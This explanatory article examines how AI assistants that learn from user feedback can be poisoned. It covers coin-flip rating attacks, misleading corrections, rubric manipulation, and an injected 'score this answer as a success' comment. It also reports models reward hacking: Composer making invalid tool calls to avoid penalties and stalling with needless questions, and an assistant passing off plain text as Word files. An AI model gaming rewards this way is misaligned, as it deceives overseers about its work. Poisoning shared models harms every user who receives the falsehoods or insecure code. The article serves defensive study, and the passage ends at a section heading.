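# Defending AI Assistants That Learn from User Feedback against Manipulation and Poisoning

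## How assistants learn from their users, and what an attacker could want

Most AI assistants run on a large language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training before release. Some developers keep training the model after release through learning from feedback in deployment, in which they collect users' reactions to the assistant's answers and repeatedly update the model on them. For example, the makers of the code editor Cursor have retrained a model in cycles of about five hours.

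An assistant that learns from user feedback usually has a shared model, one set of weights that serves all users, so a change reaches everyone. One user's correction may spare others the same mistake, but one user's praise for a falsehood may lead the model to present it to others as fact. In preference poisoning, someone deliberately gives false or strategic feedback so that training moves the model toward that person's goal.

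Users give feedback by pressing a rating button or writing a reply. Written replies, called natural-language feedback, are common. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, examined 223 conversations between people and chat models and found 101 comments on the model's previous answer, in 77 of the conversations. Only 9 of the comments were praise. Users repeated or rephrased their request in 37, asked for clarification in 24, said only that the answer was wrong in 13, and also explained what was wrong or how to fix it in 18.

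A user's comment can carry both an evaluative signal, about how good the answer was, and a directive signal, about what the answer should have been. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries only the evaluative signal.

### From a comment to a changed model

Suppose an assistant edits a program without reading it and breaks something, and the user replies that it should have checked the file first. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a complaint like this to explain its system for training OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that carries out tasks on a person's own computer. The system is a convenient example for tracing how a user's complaint changes the model's weights.

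Learning from users starts with collecting data. The user's device sends each request over the internet to the developer's server, which hosts the model. The server sorts requests into main-line turns and side turns, such as memory housekeeping. Only main-line turns can become training data. A session number links a user's complaint to the answer that prompted it.

In OpenClaw-RL, a second language model, the judge, interprets the complaint. It reads the answer together with the user's reaction and scores the answer +1, −1 or 0. Its instructions are to count thanks or moving on to the next task as success, a request to redo or change the work as failure, and an ambiguous reply as neutral. The system can run the judge several times and take the majority score. If the judge finds a usable correction in the reaction, it also writes a hint of one to three sentences, which here might be to open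 the file before editing it.

Interpreting feedback is error-prone even when nobody is trying to deceive the assistant. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model search for feedback in conversations that a person had already annotated. Of the 134 passages it marked, 58 were correct, giving a precision of 0.43 (the share of marked passages that were truly feedback) and a recall of 0.58 (the share of all feedback that it found). An assistant that reads a comment correctly must still decide what to do with it. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one user turn may imply several changes, each suited to different tasks, or may give no reliable basis for a lasting change.

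OpenClaw-RL then trains on the samples, performing an update whenever 16 have accumulated. By contrast, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained on a fixed collection of real conversations and proposed a live training loop as a next step.

A cautious developer would now evaluate the new checkpoint, the saved version of the weights, before deploying it. The published OpenClaw-RL algorithm has no such stage. It updates the weights, pushes them to the server that answers users, empties the buffer and starts again. That is reasonable for a research prototype whose aim is speed, but it leaves the judge as the only safeguard between a user's comment and the deployed model.

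### A comment as a good or bad label

The simplest way to train a model on a written comment is to keep only the user's verdict on the response. Developers can then use standard preference training methods, two of which appear repeatedly in research on poisoning.

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For one pair it is

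$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y)=\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

and training lowers the average over all the pairs collected. Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The model in training gives an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$ with probability $p_{\text{new}}(y)$; a frozen copy from before the training gives it with probability $p_{\text{old}}(y)$. The logarithm $g$ thus measures how far training has raised or lowered an answer's probability. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how tightly the method holds the model to the frozen copy. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss on that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.63.

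Users seldom supply such pairs. They react to the one answer in front of them. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, derived from a psychological theory of how people weigh gains and losses, needs only a mark of good or bad for each answer. In the compact form that Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, use, the loss on one answer is

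$$1-\sigma\big(f\beta\,[\,g(y)-z_0\,]\big)$$

The label $f$ is +1 for a good answer and −1 for a bad one. The term $g$ is the same log-ratio as in DPO, and the reference point $z_0$ is the average of that ratio over the model's current answers. The loss falls as a praised answer's ratio rises relative to this average, or as a criticised answer's ratio drops relative to it. The fuller version multiplies the $\sigma$ term by a weight, $\lambda_D$ for desirable answers and $\lambda_U$ for undesirable ones. Setting both weights to 1 gives the compact form. *MR-Align* (2025) writes the fuller version as $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$ averaged over the data.

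Those weights matter because real feedback is unbalanced. Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted about 15 complaints for every expression of approval, and dropped many of the complaints before training with KTO. Discarding complaints or raising $\lambda_D$ gives each piece of praise, including false praise, more influence on training.

The two losses also respond differently to a label that the rest of the data contradicts. In DPO, a pair's weight grows as the model's ranking of the two answers moves further from the label, so an outlying pair has the most influence when the model disagrees with it most. In KTO, an example's influence is strongest near the reference point and fades in both directions. Despite this difference, Hillel and colleagues found that poisoning works under both. Neither formula has a term for who gave the feedback or whether it was true. The closest is KTO's weight, which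 Ethayarajh and colleagues note can follow schemes more complex than two fixed values. A developer could in principle make it depend on the account.

### A correction as a hint the model never sees

A second route keeps the directive part of the comment. The developer takes the answer that the model already gave and has the model score it twice, token by token, once with only the original prompt and once with the user's reaction added. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the difference as the training signal:

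$$A_i=\log\frac{p_i^{\text{with}}}{p_i^{\text{without}}}$$

Here $p_i^{\text{with}}$ is the probability that the model gives to the token at position $i$ when its prompt includes the user's next message, and $p_i^{\text{without}}$ is the probability without that message. Both are conditional on the earlier tokens of the answer. Training reinforces tokens that the message makes more likely, for which $A_i$ is positive, and suppresses tokens that it makes less likely. After the update, the model answers more as it would have if it had seen the message, even though future prompts will not contain it. In one of their examples, the user asks for a more formal version of a draft email, and words such as "Hey" and "Quick" receive strongly negative values. An unrelated follow-up, a multiplication problem, produces values close to zero.

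Kleine Buening and colleagues feed in the user's message as written, with no judge in between. OpenClaw-RL feeds in the judge's hint, and adds the result to the evaluative signal:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{hybrid}} = w_{\text{RL}}\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{GRPO}} + w_{\text{OPD}}\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{OPD}}$$

The first loss raises or lowers the probability of the whole answer according to the judge's vote. The second moves the probabilities at each token toward those the model produces when the hint is in its context. Both losses have a weight of 1 by default.

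The directive route gives an attacker more control than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down vote does. A vote has three possible values and applies only to text the model has already written, so an attacker who can only vote has to get the model to produce the wanted words before rewarding them. A correction can include the wanted words, and it also provides far more training signal. Wang and colleagues compare the model with and without the hint on the four most likely tokens at each position, which gives 800 numbers for a 200-token answer, compared with one for a vote.

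Several features that OpenClaw-RL's designers added to keep training stable also limit this control. The comparison covers only tokens that the model already ranks among its top four, so one update cannot pull the model directly toward a word it had ranked much lower. The system caps the gap at any token at a factor of about 2.7. When it has several candidate hints, it picks the one that disturbs the model's likely tokens least. An attacker would therefore need many updates to make a large change.

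The experiments do not settle how much the extra control would help an attacker. Wang and colleagues simulated a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher who shared one model, and counted the sessions it took for the model's opening reply to suit each user three times in a row. Training took an average of 14.1 sessions on votes alone, 29.7 on hints alone, and 10.3 on both. Hints alone were slow because many user reactions contain no hints. But the simulated teacher could give only general directions, such as to make a comment friendlier, and the teaching assistant was similarly restricted. None of the simulated users gave a precise, malicious correction.

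### Rubrics and memory

Feedback can also act on the judge. Many training systems grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual way of turning one into a reward:

$$r_{\mathcal{R}}(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k,x,y)$$

The grade of answer $y$ is the weighted sum of its scores $s$ on the $K$ criteria $c_k$, with weights $w_k$. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) describes how to derive the criteria from comments people left in the margins of documents. A model infers a first rubric, uses it to predict what the commenters would write, and revises it where its predictions differ from the actual comments. The method has so far had only a proof-of-concept test, partly on synthetic comments.

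A false criterion is more useful to an attacker than a false label because it changes the grade of every answer the judge reads afterwards, whereas a false label affects training through one answer. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) studies how edits to a judge's instructions can gradually shift its preferences. In its refinement procedure, a model receives a batch of comparisons with the judge's verdicts and the correct labels, then proposes general changes to the instructions that would make the judge agree with the labels more often. If users supplied those labels, the model could turn a consistent set of false ones into a general rule.

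In the last route, the assistant learns without changing its weights, by writing a note about what went wrong and consulting it on later tasks. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests such agents with either a single bit indicating whether the task ended correctly or the correct answer itself, supplied after the work is done. The distinction between evaluative and directive signals therefore applies even without training, but the reach of a bad lesson changes. A note in one user's private memory misleads only that user, and an operator who finds it can delete it. If all users share the memory, the reach is closer to that of a shared model.

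Keeping lessons in private notes seems to avoid much of the problem, but developers may give up the faster learning that comes from training one model on several users. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, training a separate model for each user took about as long as using either of two memory systems, averaging 15.0 sessions against 15.1. Training was faster only when the three users shared a model, taking 10.3 sessions against 14.5 and 14.9 for the memory systems. Wang and colleagues suspect that the users' goals overlapped, so that progress on one helped the others. If so, the advantage of training weights in this small test came from the same spillover between users that makes poisoning worthwhile.

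### What an ordinary user controls

Research on data poisoning often assumes an attacker with privileged access, such as the ability to write training examples directly. Hillel and colleagues instead assume an ordinary user, who chooses the prompt $x$ and the label $f$, while the model always writes the answer $y$. This attacker cannot change the training code or remove other people's feedback. But the prompt strongly influences the answer, so the attacker asks the model to pick at random between a true and a false statement, then rewards the false one.

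Their threat model does not cover the options that natural-language feedback gives an attacker, whose reaction is now free text that reaches a judge, a hint or a rubric. Assistants that act on a computer give the attacker still more options. In OpenClaw-RL the judge also reads tool output, and its instructions treat a tool result without errors as a sign of success. Those tools run on the user's own machine, so a malicious user could make them report whatever they liked. An ordinary user can also open more accounts, up to whatever limit the operator enforces. Coordinated feedback, in which several accounts push toward the same goal, may therefore come from many people or from one patient person.

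Hillel and colleagues study attackers who want the model to assert invented facts, write insecure code, or repeat false financial news. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could also undo the model's safety training by rewarding evasive or rule-breaking answers, and they state that their method does not by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones. Attackers could also have commercial or political motives, since somebody would pay for an assistant that recommends one product slightly too often or describes a candidate slightly too warmly.

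Poisoning differs from prompt injection, the better-known attack on assistants, in which the attacker hides an instruction in material that the assistant reads while working, such as a web page or an email. *SecOPD* (2026), which proposes a defence against prompt injection, models it as two inputs with the same user request and task, one of which also has a foreign instruction in its untrusted data. Prompt injection affects the current session and leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas poisoning later harms people who never saw the attacker's text. The two attacks can overlap, since a comment telling the judge to "score this answer as a success" would use an injected instruction to poison what the assistant learns.

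### Four sources of bad feedback

Most bad feedback probably doesn't come from attackers. Careless users press the wrong button, change the subject or complain about an answer they did not read. Their errors vary and tend to weaken learning rather than steer it. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on two sets of about 14,000 conversations, one selected for containing feedback and one drawn at random. On a test of how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a rival's, the selected set raised the score from 49.3 to 51.9, and the random set raised it to 50.7. On hard mathematics and coding prompts, the random set lowered the score slightly, from 14.0 to 13.4.

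Trolls give false feedback on purpose, for amusement or out of spite. A lone troll who praises nonsense one day and insults good answers the next adds noise, much as a careless user does. Trolls are more dangerous when they settle on the same joke, because their feedback then pushes the assistant in one direction.

Members of a coordinated group can agree on a topic and the answer they want the assistant to give, then phrase each comment to look like an ordinary correction. They can also query the updated model to see whether the campaign is working.

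Honest users whose approval is a poor guide to quality are the hardest to think of as a threat. The best evidence about them comes from an experiment with no attacker. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) had small language models work on simulated tasks by day and trained them each night on the attempts that a separate model judged successful from the user's reaction. One version of this judge misclassified polite resignation as approval, and three of the five models trained on its judgments collapsed after the first night. An improved version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. In an online-shopping test where the simulated user knew whether the purchase was right, four of the five models trained with this version stayed close to the best achievable level for two weeks, then slowly declined.

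On a customer-service test the model did much worse, although it read the reactions correctly. The simulated customer could see the conversation but not the company's database, so it could not tell whether the model had done the task. In 80% of the attempts the model learned from, it had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. Kongsilp's models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and a larger model might recover better from bad examples. But the customer still would not be able to see the database. Checking the customer's identity or sincerity would not help either, because these customers had no hidden purpose and meant their thanks.

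## The case for learning from everyone's feedback

Developers who train on live feedback know that much of it is wrong, but their case does not depend on trusting any single user. They argue that real users reveal problems that simulations miss, and that individual errors average out in a large batch. They also argue that tests before each release catch a model that has got worse, and that people with work to finish notice when a model cheats. Cursor's researchers made most of these arguments in March 2026, when they described how they train the company's coding model, Composer.

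### What simulations leave out

If a developer stops training a model at release, the tasks it is used for afterward do nothing to improve it. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats this as a waste and proposes a loop in which each improved model is redeployed, generates better training data than its predecessor, and is trained on that data.

Simulation works unusually well for programming because a developer can copy a codebase, let the model work on the copy and test the result. Simulating the user is much harder. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, points out that a person directs and corrects Composer as it works, and that a model simulating this person introduces errors. The paper uses reinforcement learning (RL), which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and takes the rewards from real sessions to avoid simulating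 the user.

Real requests differ from test questions. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares public benchmarks with tasks from the company's own engineers. The engineers' requests were shorter, with a median length of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the benchmarks. Yet they called for much larger changes, with a median of 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10. Training only on long, precise requests gives a model little practice at interpreting short, vague ones.

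Simulations can also be misleading about how the model behaves. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and that it behaves differently in training than in production.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

In each cycle, software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards and uses them to adjust all of the model's weights. It then runs a set of tests on the new checkpoint and deploys it if they show no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day.

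The process is fast because Jackson and colleagues want the reactions in each batch to come from the version of the model they are training, or nearly so. Older data would make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. But nobody can read billions of tokens in five hours, so the averaging and the tests have to replace human review.

Averaging reactions reduces independent errors. If each reaction is off by a typical amount $s$ in a random direction, the mean of $n$ reactions is off by about $s/\sqrt{n}$, so with ten thousand reactions the error is about $s/100$. Jackson and colleagues find the reward from live use so noisy that they need large batches to see progress.

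Kongsilp's small models show that one error in a small batch can do a lot of damage. In 20 of the simulated shopping runs, the judge accepted at most six lessons on the first night. In seven of these runs, the model learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of the seven ended with scores between 0 and 3 out of 100. Only one of the other thirteen ended below 28, and in that run the judge never accepted a lesson.

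However, averaging removes only the errors that differ from user to user. If most customers thank the assistant for work they cannot check, averaging does not remove their shared mistake. It also does not remove the influence of attackers who agree on a target, and some poisoning research has found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

Cursor measured the benefit with an A/B test, which compares results from users given different versions of a product. The test covered Composer 1.5 in the editor's Auto setting, where Cursor picks the model for the user. The model's edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response times fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures probably also overlap with the reactions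 that the training rewards. Still, they reflect what people did with the answers in their own work, which no benchmark can measure.

An edit that the user keeps is also better evidence than a polite reply. Kongsilp suggests that assistants should learn from what users do, because a customer who gives up politely still doesn't buy anything, and a later return or cancellation can reveal a failure that the customer missed at the time. This helps most with honest users, since an attacker could open a throwaway project and keep every bad edit in it with almost no effort.

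### Can users expose a model that cheats?

A model trained on rewards often finds ways to collect them without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues concede that live training increases this risk, because the model can exploit any flaw in how the company records or scores user behaviour. But they argue that live training also makes cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. Real users are less forgiving, so every attempted hack reveals a flaw in the training system. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is better by definition.

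Cursor's later experience supports the point about simulation. In May 2026, Cursor reported training Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase, and the model must rebuild it so that the tests pass. Cursor found that creating tasks on this scale can lead to unexpected reward hacking.

The first of two cases from Composer's live training involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded every example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for them. The engineers fixed this by keeping these examples and counting them as negative.

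In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Composer therefore learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Staff monitoring the model noticed the fall and changed the reward function, which stabilised the share.

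Cursor repaired both faults, but neither case shows that users exposed the cheat. Monitoring revealed the needless questions, and Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they discovered the broken tool calls. They do not credit the release tests with either discovery. The needless questions are better evidence for watching the right statistic than for relying on complaints. That fault was also easy to detect in a statistic because it changed Composer's behaviour across many tasks. A bias that appeared only when users asked about one product would hardly change an overall rate.

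Kongsilp's shopping experiments give firmer support to the idea that feedback from an outside user keeps training from going wrong. Models that learned from their own judgment of their work climbed from about 13 points to an average of 55 in a week, then fell to 27 by the end of the second. Models that learned only from the user's verdict averaged 42 at that point, although individual runs ranged from 14 to 61. Models that read the user's words and then judged their own work did no better than those without a user, ending at 23. The user's feedback therefore helped when models learned directly from the verdict instead of judging their own work. However, the user was simulated and always knew whether the purchase was right.

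### What the release tests cover

CursorBench, the main test that Jackson and colleagues name, consists of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's engineers. Cursor grades the answers on correctness, code quality, efficiency and how the model works with the user, and regularly replaces the tasks with harder ones. Other tests check, for example, how the model handles ambiguous requests. Cursor also combines online and offline evaluation to compare models, so it does not rely only on a fixed set of questions.

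CursorBench's tasks come from inside the company, so an outsider who poisons the feedback does not change the test. This is an advantage over checking a model against the same users who trained it. CursorBench would probably detect poisoning that made Composer a worse programmer in general. It would probably miss a model that had learned to recommend one unsafe software package in a rare situation, unless an engineer had included that situation in the test. General tests can miss even a widespread change. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, though the update had passed its checks before release.

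### Live training beyond Composer

Other developers use live feedback less directly. Cognition, the company behind the coding tool Windsurf, says that feedback from production drives its training runs. In its example, though, engineers realised that their agent lacked efficient tools for tracing definitions through a codebase, built the tools, and retrained the model with them. A false complaint would have to convince an engineer before it changed anything.

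The software project RLinf comes closer to Cursor's method. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a program that automatically receives user interactions, computes rewards, updates the model and returns the new weights to the live service. RLinf's developers suggest trying this first on users who opt in to experiments. That would limit the harm from an accident, but an attacker can also opt in and would have more influence in a smaller group.

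Even at Cursor, live feedback supplements simulated training, which Jackson and colleagues call the primary method for coding models. SpaceX has since bought the company for $60 billion (The Information, *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*) and renamed the product Grok Build (Smith, 2026, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*).

Jackson and colleagues expected feedback to become less frequent but clearer as Composer took on longer tasks. They were also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Both changes would leave fewer user reactions to average over. But if Cursor kept each organisation's weights separate, a bad lesson learned from one organisation's users would not affect the others.

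### When most of the comments are misleading

None of Cursor's published results show how much wrong feedback a model can tolerate. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, using small models that people could run as personal assistants. They built 1,800 research tasks from AI papers and their code, and 2,000 office tasks from company files, and kept another 200 of each for testing. In a typical research task, the assistant checks a paper's reported results and writes them to a file. It makes one attempt that counts and receives one response, a score between 0 and 1 with a written comment. A larger language model plays the user and grades the work against a hidden rubric.

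One attempt gives the model little to compare, so Tan and colleagues have it make seven more in private copies of the original files. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the task, the first attempt and the user's response, and writes a new rubric. It then scores the seven new attempts by that rubric, without seeing the user's response again. Training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average and suppresses those below it.

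For the main model, Gemma4-E4B-IT, scores rose from 21.30 to 41.22 out of 100 on the unseen research tasks and from 40.24 to 46.81 on the unseen office tasks. During deployment, the learning assistant beat a frozen copy by an average of 10.66 points on research tasks and 4.54 on office tasks. Its average on seven tests of general ability did not fall. A simpler method that trained only on the first attempt and its score reached 36.95 on the unseen research tasks and 44.54 on the unseen office tasks. The new method also did best with a second model, Qwen3.5-9B.

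Most of the improvement did not depend on user feedback, though. The research score still reached 37.39 when the frozen model wrote its rubrics from the task alone. User feedback added only 3.83 points of the almost 20-point gain.

To test the effect of bad feedback, Tan and colleagues told the simulated user to write misleading comments on a random 20%, 50% or 80% of tasks. They trained the model on 320 research tasks and tested it on others it had not seen. Performance declined gradually as the share of misleading comments grew, but even at 80% the model still did better than both the untrained model and the version without feedback.

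| Training on research tasks | Score on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 21.30 |
| 320 tasks, no user feedback | 28.23 |
| 320 tasks, 80% of comments misleading | 28.95 |
| 320 tasks, scores without comments | 29.10 |
| 300 tasks, accurate feedback | 32.56 |

After about this much training, accurate feedback gave a gain of about four points over no feedback. When 80% of the comments were misleading, the gain was less than one point. The model kept improving because it had another source of information, not because the honest 20% of comments outweighed the rest. A separate check on 100 tasks is consistent with this. The rubric's ranking of the seven attempts had an average correlation with their true ranking of 0.816 with accurate feedback, 0.677 without feedback and 0.672 with wrong feedback.

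Part of the protection comes from how the method compares attempts. Suppose the rubric gives attempt $k$ the score $\hat r_k = R_k + b + e_k$, where $R_k$ is its true quality, $b$ is an error common to all seven attempts and $e_k$ is an error specific to that one. Subtracting the group's average (marked with a bar) gives

$$\hat r_k-\bar{\hat r}=(R_k-\bar R)+(e_k-\bar e)$$

and $b$ disappears. A comment that makes the rubric equally harsh on every attempt therefore has no effect on this comparison. But an attacker would aim at $e_k$, with a criterion that favours the attempts containing some wanted phrase or product.

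The rest of the protection comes from the task description, which the frozen model reads alongside the comment. In one case, a misleading comment demanded a report instead of a data file and replaced a claimed figure of 7.8% with an invented 12.5%. The new rubric included neither change. In another, the task ranked the highest average first, the comment told the assistant to reverse the order, and one criterion in the new rubric included the reversal. Many requests to an assistant come with no such specification. A user who asks which product to buy, for example, gives the judge little to check a false comment against.

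The simulated user was not a reliable check on cheating either. In early training runs on office tasks, the assistant could save plain text under the name of a Word document and still get partial credit from the simulated user, and it did so more often as training continued. Tan and colleagues stopped this with an automatic test that gives a score of zero if the file is missing or malformed.

Tan and colleagues also kept the numerical scores accurate, even when the comments were misleading. The false comments concerned individual tasks and did not push toward a common goal across them. Even if they had, a test of general skill would have been a poor way to detect a planted preference. Cursor's evidence has a similar gap because it covers only the reactions of ordinary users and a model exploiting its own reward. Neither Cursor nor Tan and colleagues tested a group of users who falsify both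 scores and comments to teach a shared model the same thing.

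## The case for keeping user feedback away from the shared model

Software engineers treat anything a stranger can send to a program as untrusted input, which the program must check before using. On the strictest view of learning from users, this rule also covers ratings and corrections. They should not change weights that serve everybody else, because the developer does not know who sent them and the sender controlled the conversation they came from.

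People who defend online services have held a version of this view for years. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, drew on experience fighting spam and fraud at Google and advised designers to assume that people will turn any feedback mechanism against legitimate users and content. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) lists manipulated feedback among the attacks on systems that learn while in use. Its example is a travel assistant that learns from ratings which flight providers its users prefer. A provider would have an obvious reason to submit its own ratings if it could.

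The main experimental evidence comes from Hillel and colleagues, who give three reasons developers have considered feedback a small risk. First, honest users should far outnumber malicious ones. Second, earlier research suggested that preference training changes a model's tone, style and willingness to refuse, but not its factual knowledge. Third, users can only rate what the model has written, so they cannot write training examples themselves.

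### Rewarding one side of a coin flip

The attack gets around the limit on what users can write. A model will rarely claim unprompted that an invented animal exists, so an attacker who waited for that claim would have little to reward. Instead, the attacker asks the model to choose at random between that claim and a true statement, and gives a thumbs-up when it picks the claim. The developer's logs then contain a false statement that the model wrote and a user liked.

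For the attack to affect other people, the prompt must resemble the question they will ask, so that the lesson carries over. The model must also give the false answer often enough for the attacker to reward it, but not every time, because rewarding an answer the model was already certain to give teaches it almost nothing.

A simplified calculation shows why near-even odds suit the attacker best. Treat the reply as a single choice, with probability $p$ for the false answer and $1-p$ for the true one, and let $u=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log-odds that training adjusts. Rewarding the false answer raises $\log p$, and

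$$\frac{d\log p}{du}=1-p$$

so the push on the log-odds fades as the model becomes certain of the false answer. The attacker also has to wait for that answer, which appears in a share $p$ of attempts. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to

$$p\,(1-p)$$

which peaks at 0.25 when $p=0.5$. When $p$ is 0.01 or 0.99 the product is about 0.01, or 25 times smaller. Giving the true answer a thumbs-down whenever it appears yields the same product, so the attacker can make use of both outcomes.

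The model's uncertainty about which statement to pick explains the advantage better than the log-ratio $g$ in the training loss does. Hillel and colleagues describe the advantage as coming from prompts for which $g$ is near zero, but at the start of training the model and its frozen copy are identical, so $g$ is zero for every answer, however likely.

Real models came close enough to even odds. GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43% of samples and Qwen 2.5-7B in about 47%. Zephyr-7B, the model in the main experiments, included it in 68% of replies, sometimes with extra text around it. Hillel and colleagues could not train GPT-5 on the resulting feedback, so its figure shows only that a much stronger model also follows such instructions.

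### What 200 bad ratings changed

For the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 examples of feedback. Of these, 1,800 came from a public collection of ordinary preference data and 200 from a simulated attacker. A program assembled the attacker's prompts, answers and labels, so the attack never ran against a live service. The researchers used KTO, which needs only a good or bad label for each answer, and training took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

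The false lessons were about an invented animal called a wag, financial headlines such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, and an insecure coding habit. The code did not check that it had connected to the genuine server, so someone on the network could read or alter the traffic.

In most of the tests, the model had to choose between a true and a false answer, this time without being told to choose at random. Before training, it picked the false claim about the animal 5% of the time. After training, it did so 51% of the time, or 65% if the attacker had ended each prompt with the question that other users would ask. For the financial headlines, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. It started high because small models readily guess about markets. On the coding questions, the poisoned model chose the insecure version 53% of the time and wrote the insecure pattern in 60% of its answers to open-ended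 requests.

Scores on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, hardly changed. A developer who checked only general ability before release would have deployed the poisoned model.

Hillel and colleagues also tested whether honest feedback dilutes malicious feedback when there is far more of it. They combined 100 poisoned examples about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, so just under 1% of the data was poisoned. The model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. They attribute this to the poisoned examples all pushing the model the same way, while ordinary feedback on other subjects pushes it in unrelated directions and cancels little of the attack.

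The design of the test probably helped the attacker. The ordinary examples came from a general collection, which would have contained few, if any, honest users correcting those particular headlines. Training also used batches of 33, so adding honest examples mostly added more batches rather than reducing a poisoned example's share of its own batch. A developer who averages feedback over very large batches, as Cursor does, would give each bad example less weight. Even one in a hundred is a large share of the feedback that a popular assistant receives.

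### Where the attack fell short

A question with two options makes the attack look stronger than it is. Guessing would pick the false claim half the time, so a rate of 51% means that the model no longer chose the true answer more often, but chose the false one only slightly more often than chance.

People also rarely ask an assistant to choose between two prepared statements; they ask open-ended questions, such as what something is. When Hillel and colleagues asked the model open-ended questions, the invented animal and the false headlines hardly appeared in the answers. With training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model gave the kind of answer it would have given before training. The falsehood reached 16% of open-ended answers only in a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, and an attacker who supplied half of all feedback could not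 hide among other users.

| Target and method | Poisoned examples | False choice between two options | False open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 51–65% | No clear effect |
| Financial news, KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 80.7% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code, KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 53% | 60% |
| Invented facts, KTO | 5,000 of 10,000 | Not reported | 16% |
| Invented animal, DPO | 200 of 2,000 | 11% | 5% |
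| Invented animal, attacker writes the training data | 200 of 2,000 | 97% | 93% |

The limits on ordinary users seem to explain much of this failure. When Hillel and colleagues put false answers straight into the training data, paired with the plain question, the same number of examples produced the falsehood in 93% of open-ended answers. Preference training can therefore teach a model of this size a new falsehood. The coin-flip attacker struggles because the reward is attached to an odd prompt that nobody else will type.

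That is less reassuring for an assistant that learns from written corrections, because a user can ask the plain question and reply with the false answer. Hillel and colleagues tested only ratings, so it is unknown how much this would help an attacker.

The results under DPO, which trains on pairs of answers, are also much weaker than those under KTO. Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable, but the two-option figure for the invented animal was 11% under DPO, against 51% to 65% under KTO. Their wording leaves it unclear whether 11% is the final rate or the increase, but it is far below the KTO result either way. The experiment supports their claim that the vulnerability is not unique to one loss function, but suggests that the choice of method matters a good deal.

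The attack on code was the most successful in realistic use, and Hillel and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Programmers sometimes switch off the security check, so the model had already learned the pattern and training only had to make it more common. Teaching the model that an unknown animal exists meant overriding its usual answer. If this explanation is right, attackers would do best where the model could already plausibly give several answers, for example when a user asks which software library to install or which of several similar products to buy. Users would also struggle to notice such a bias, because each answer would look acceptable on its own.

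All of this evidence comes from two small open models and a handful of topics. As Hillel and colleagues acknowledge, commercial developers may have safeguards that outsiders cannot examine. However, the strict view does not depend on the attack working every time. If a few hundred ratings can make a coding assistant write insecure code for everyone, supporters of this view can reasonably ask the developer to show that the safeguards work before training the shared model on strangers' feedback.

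### Who would poison an assistant?

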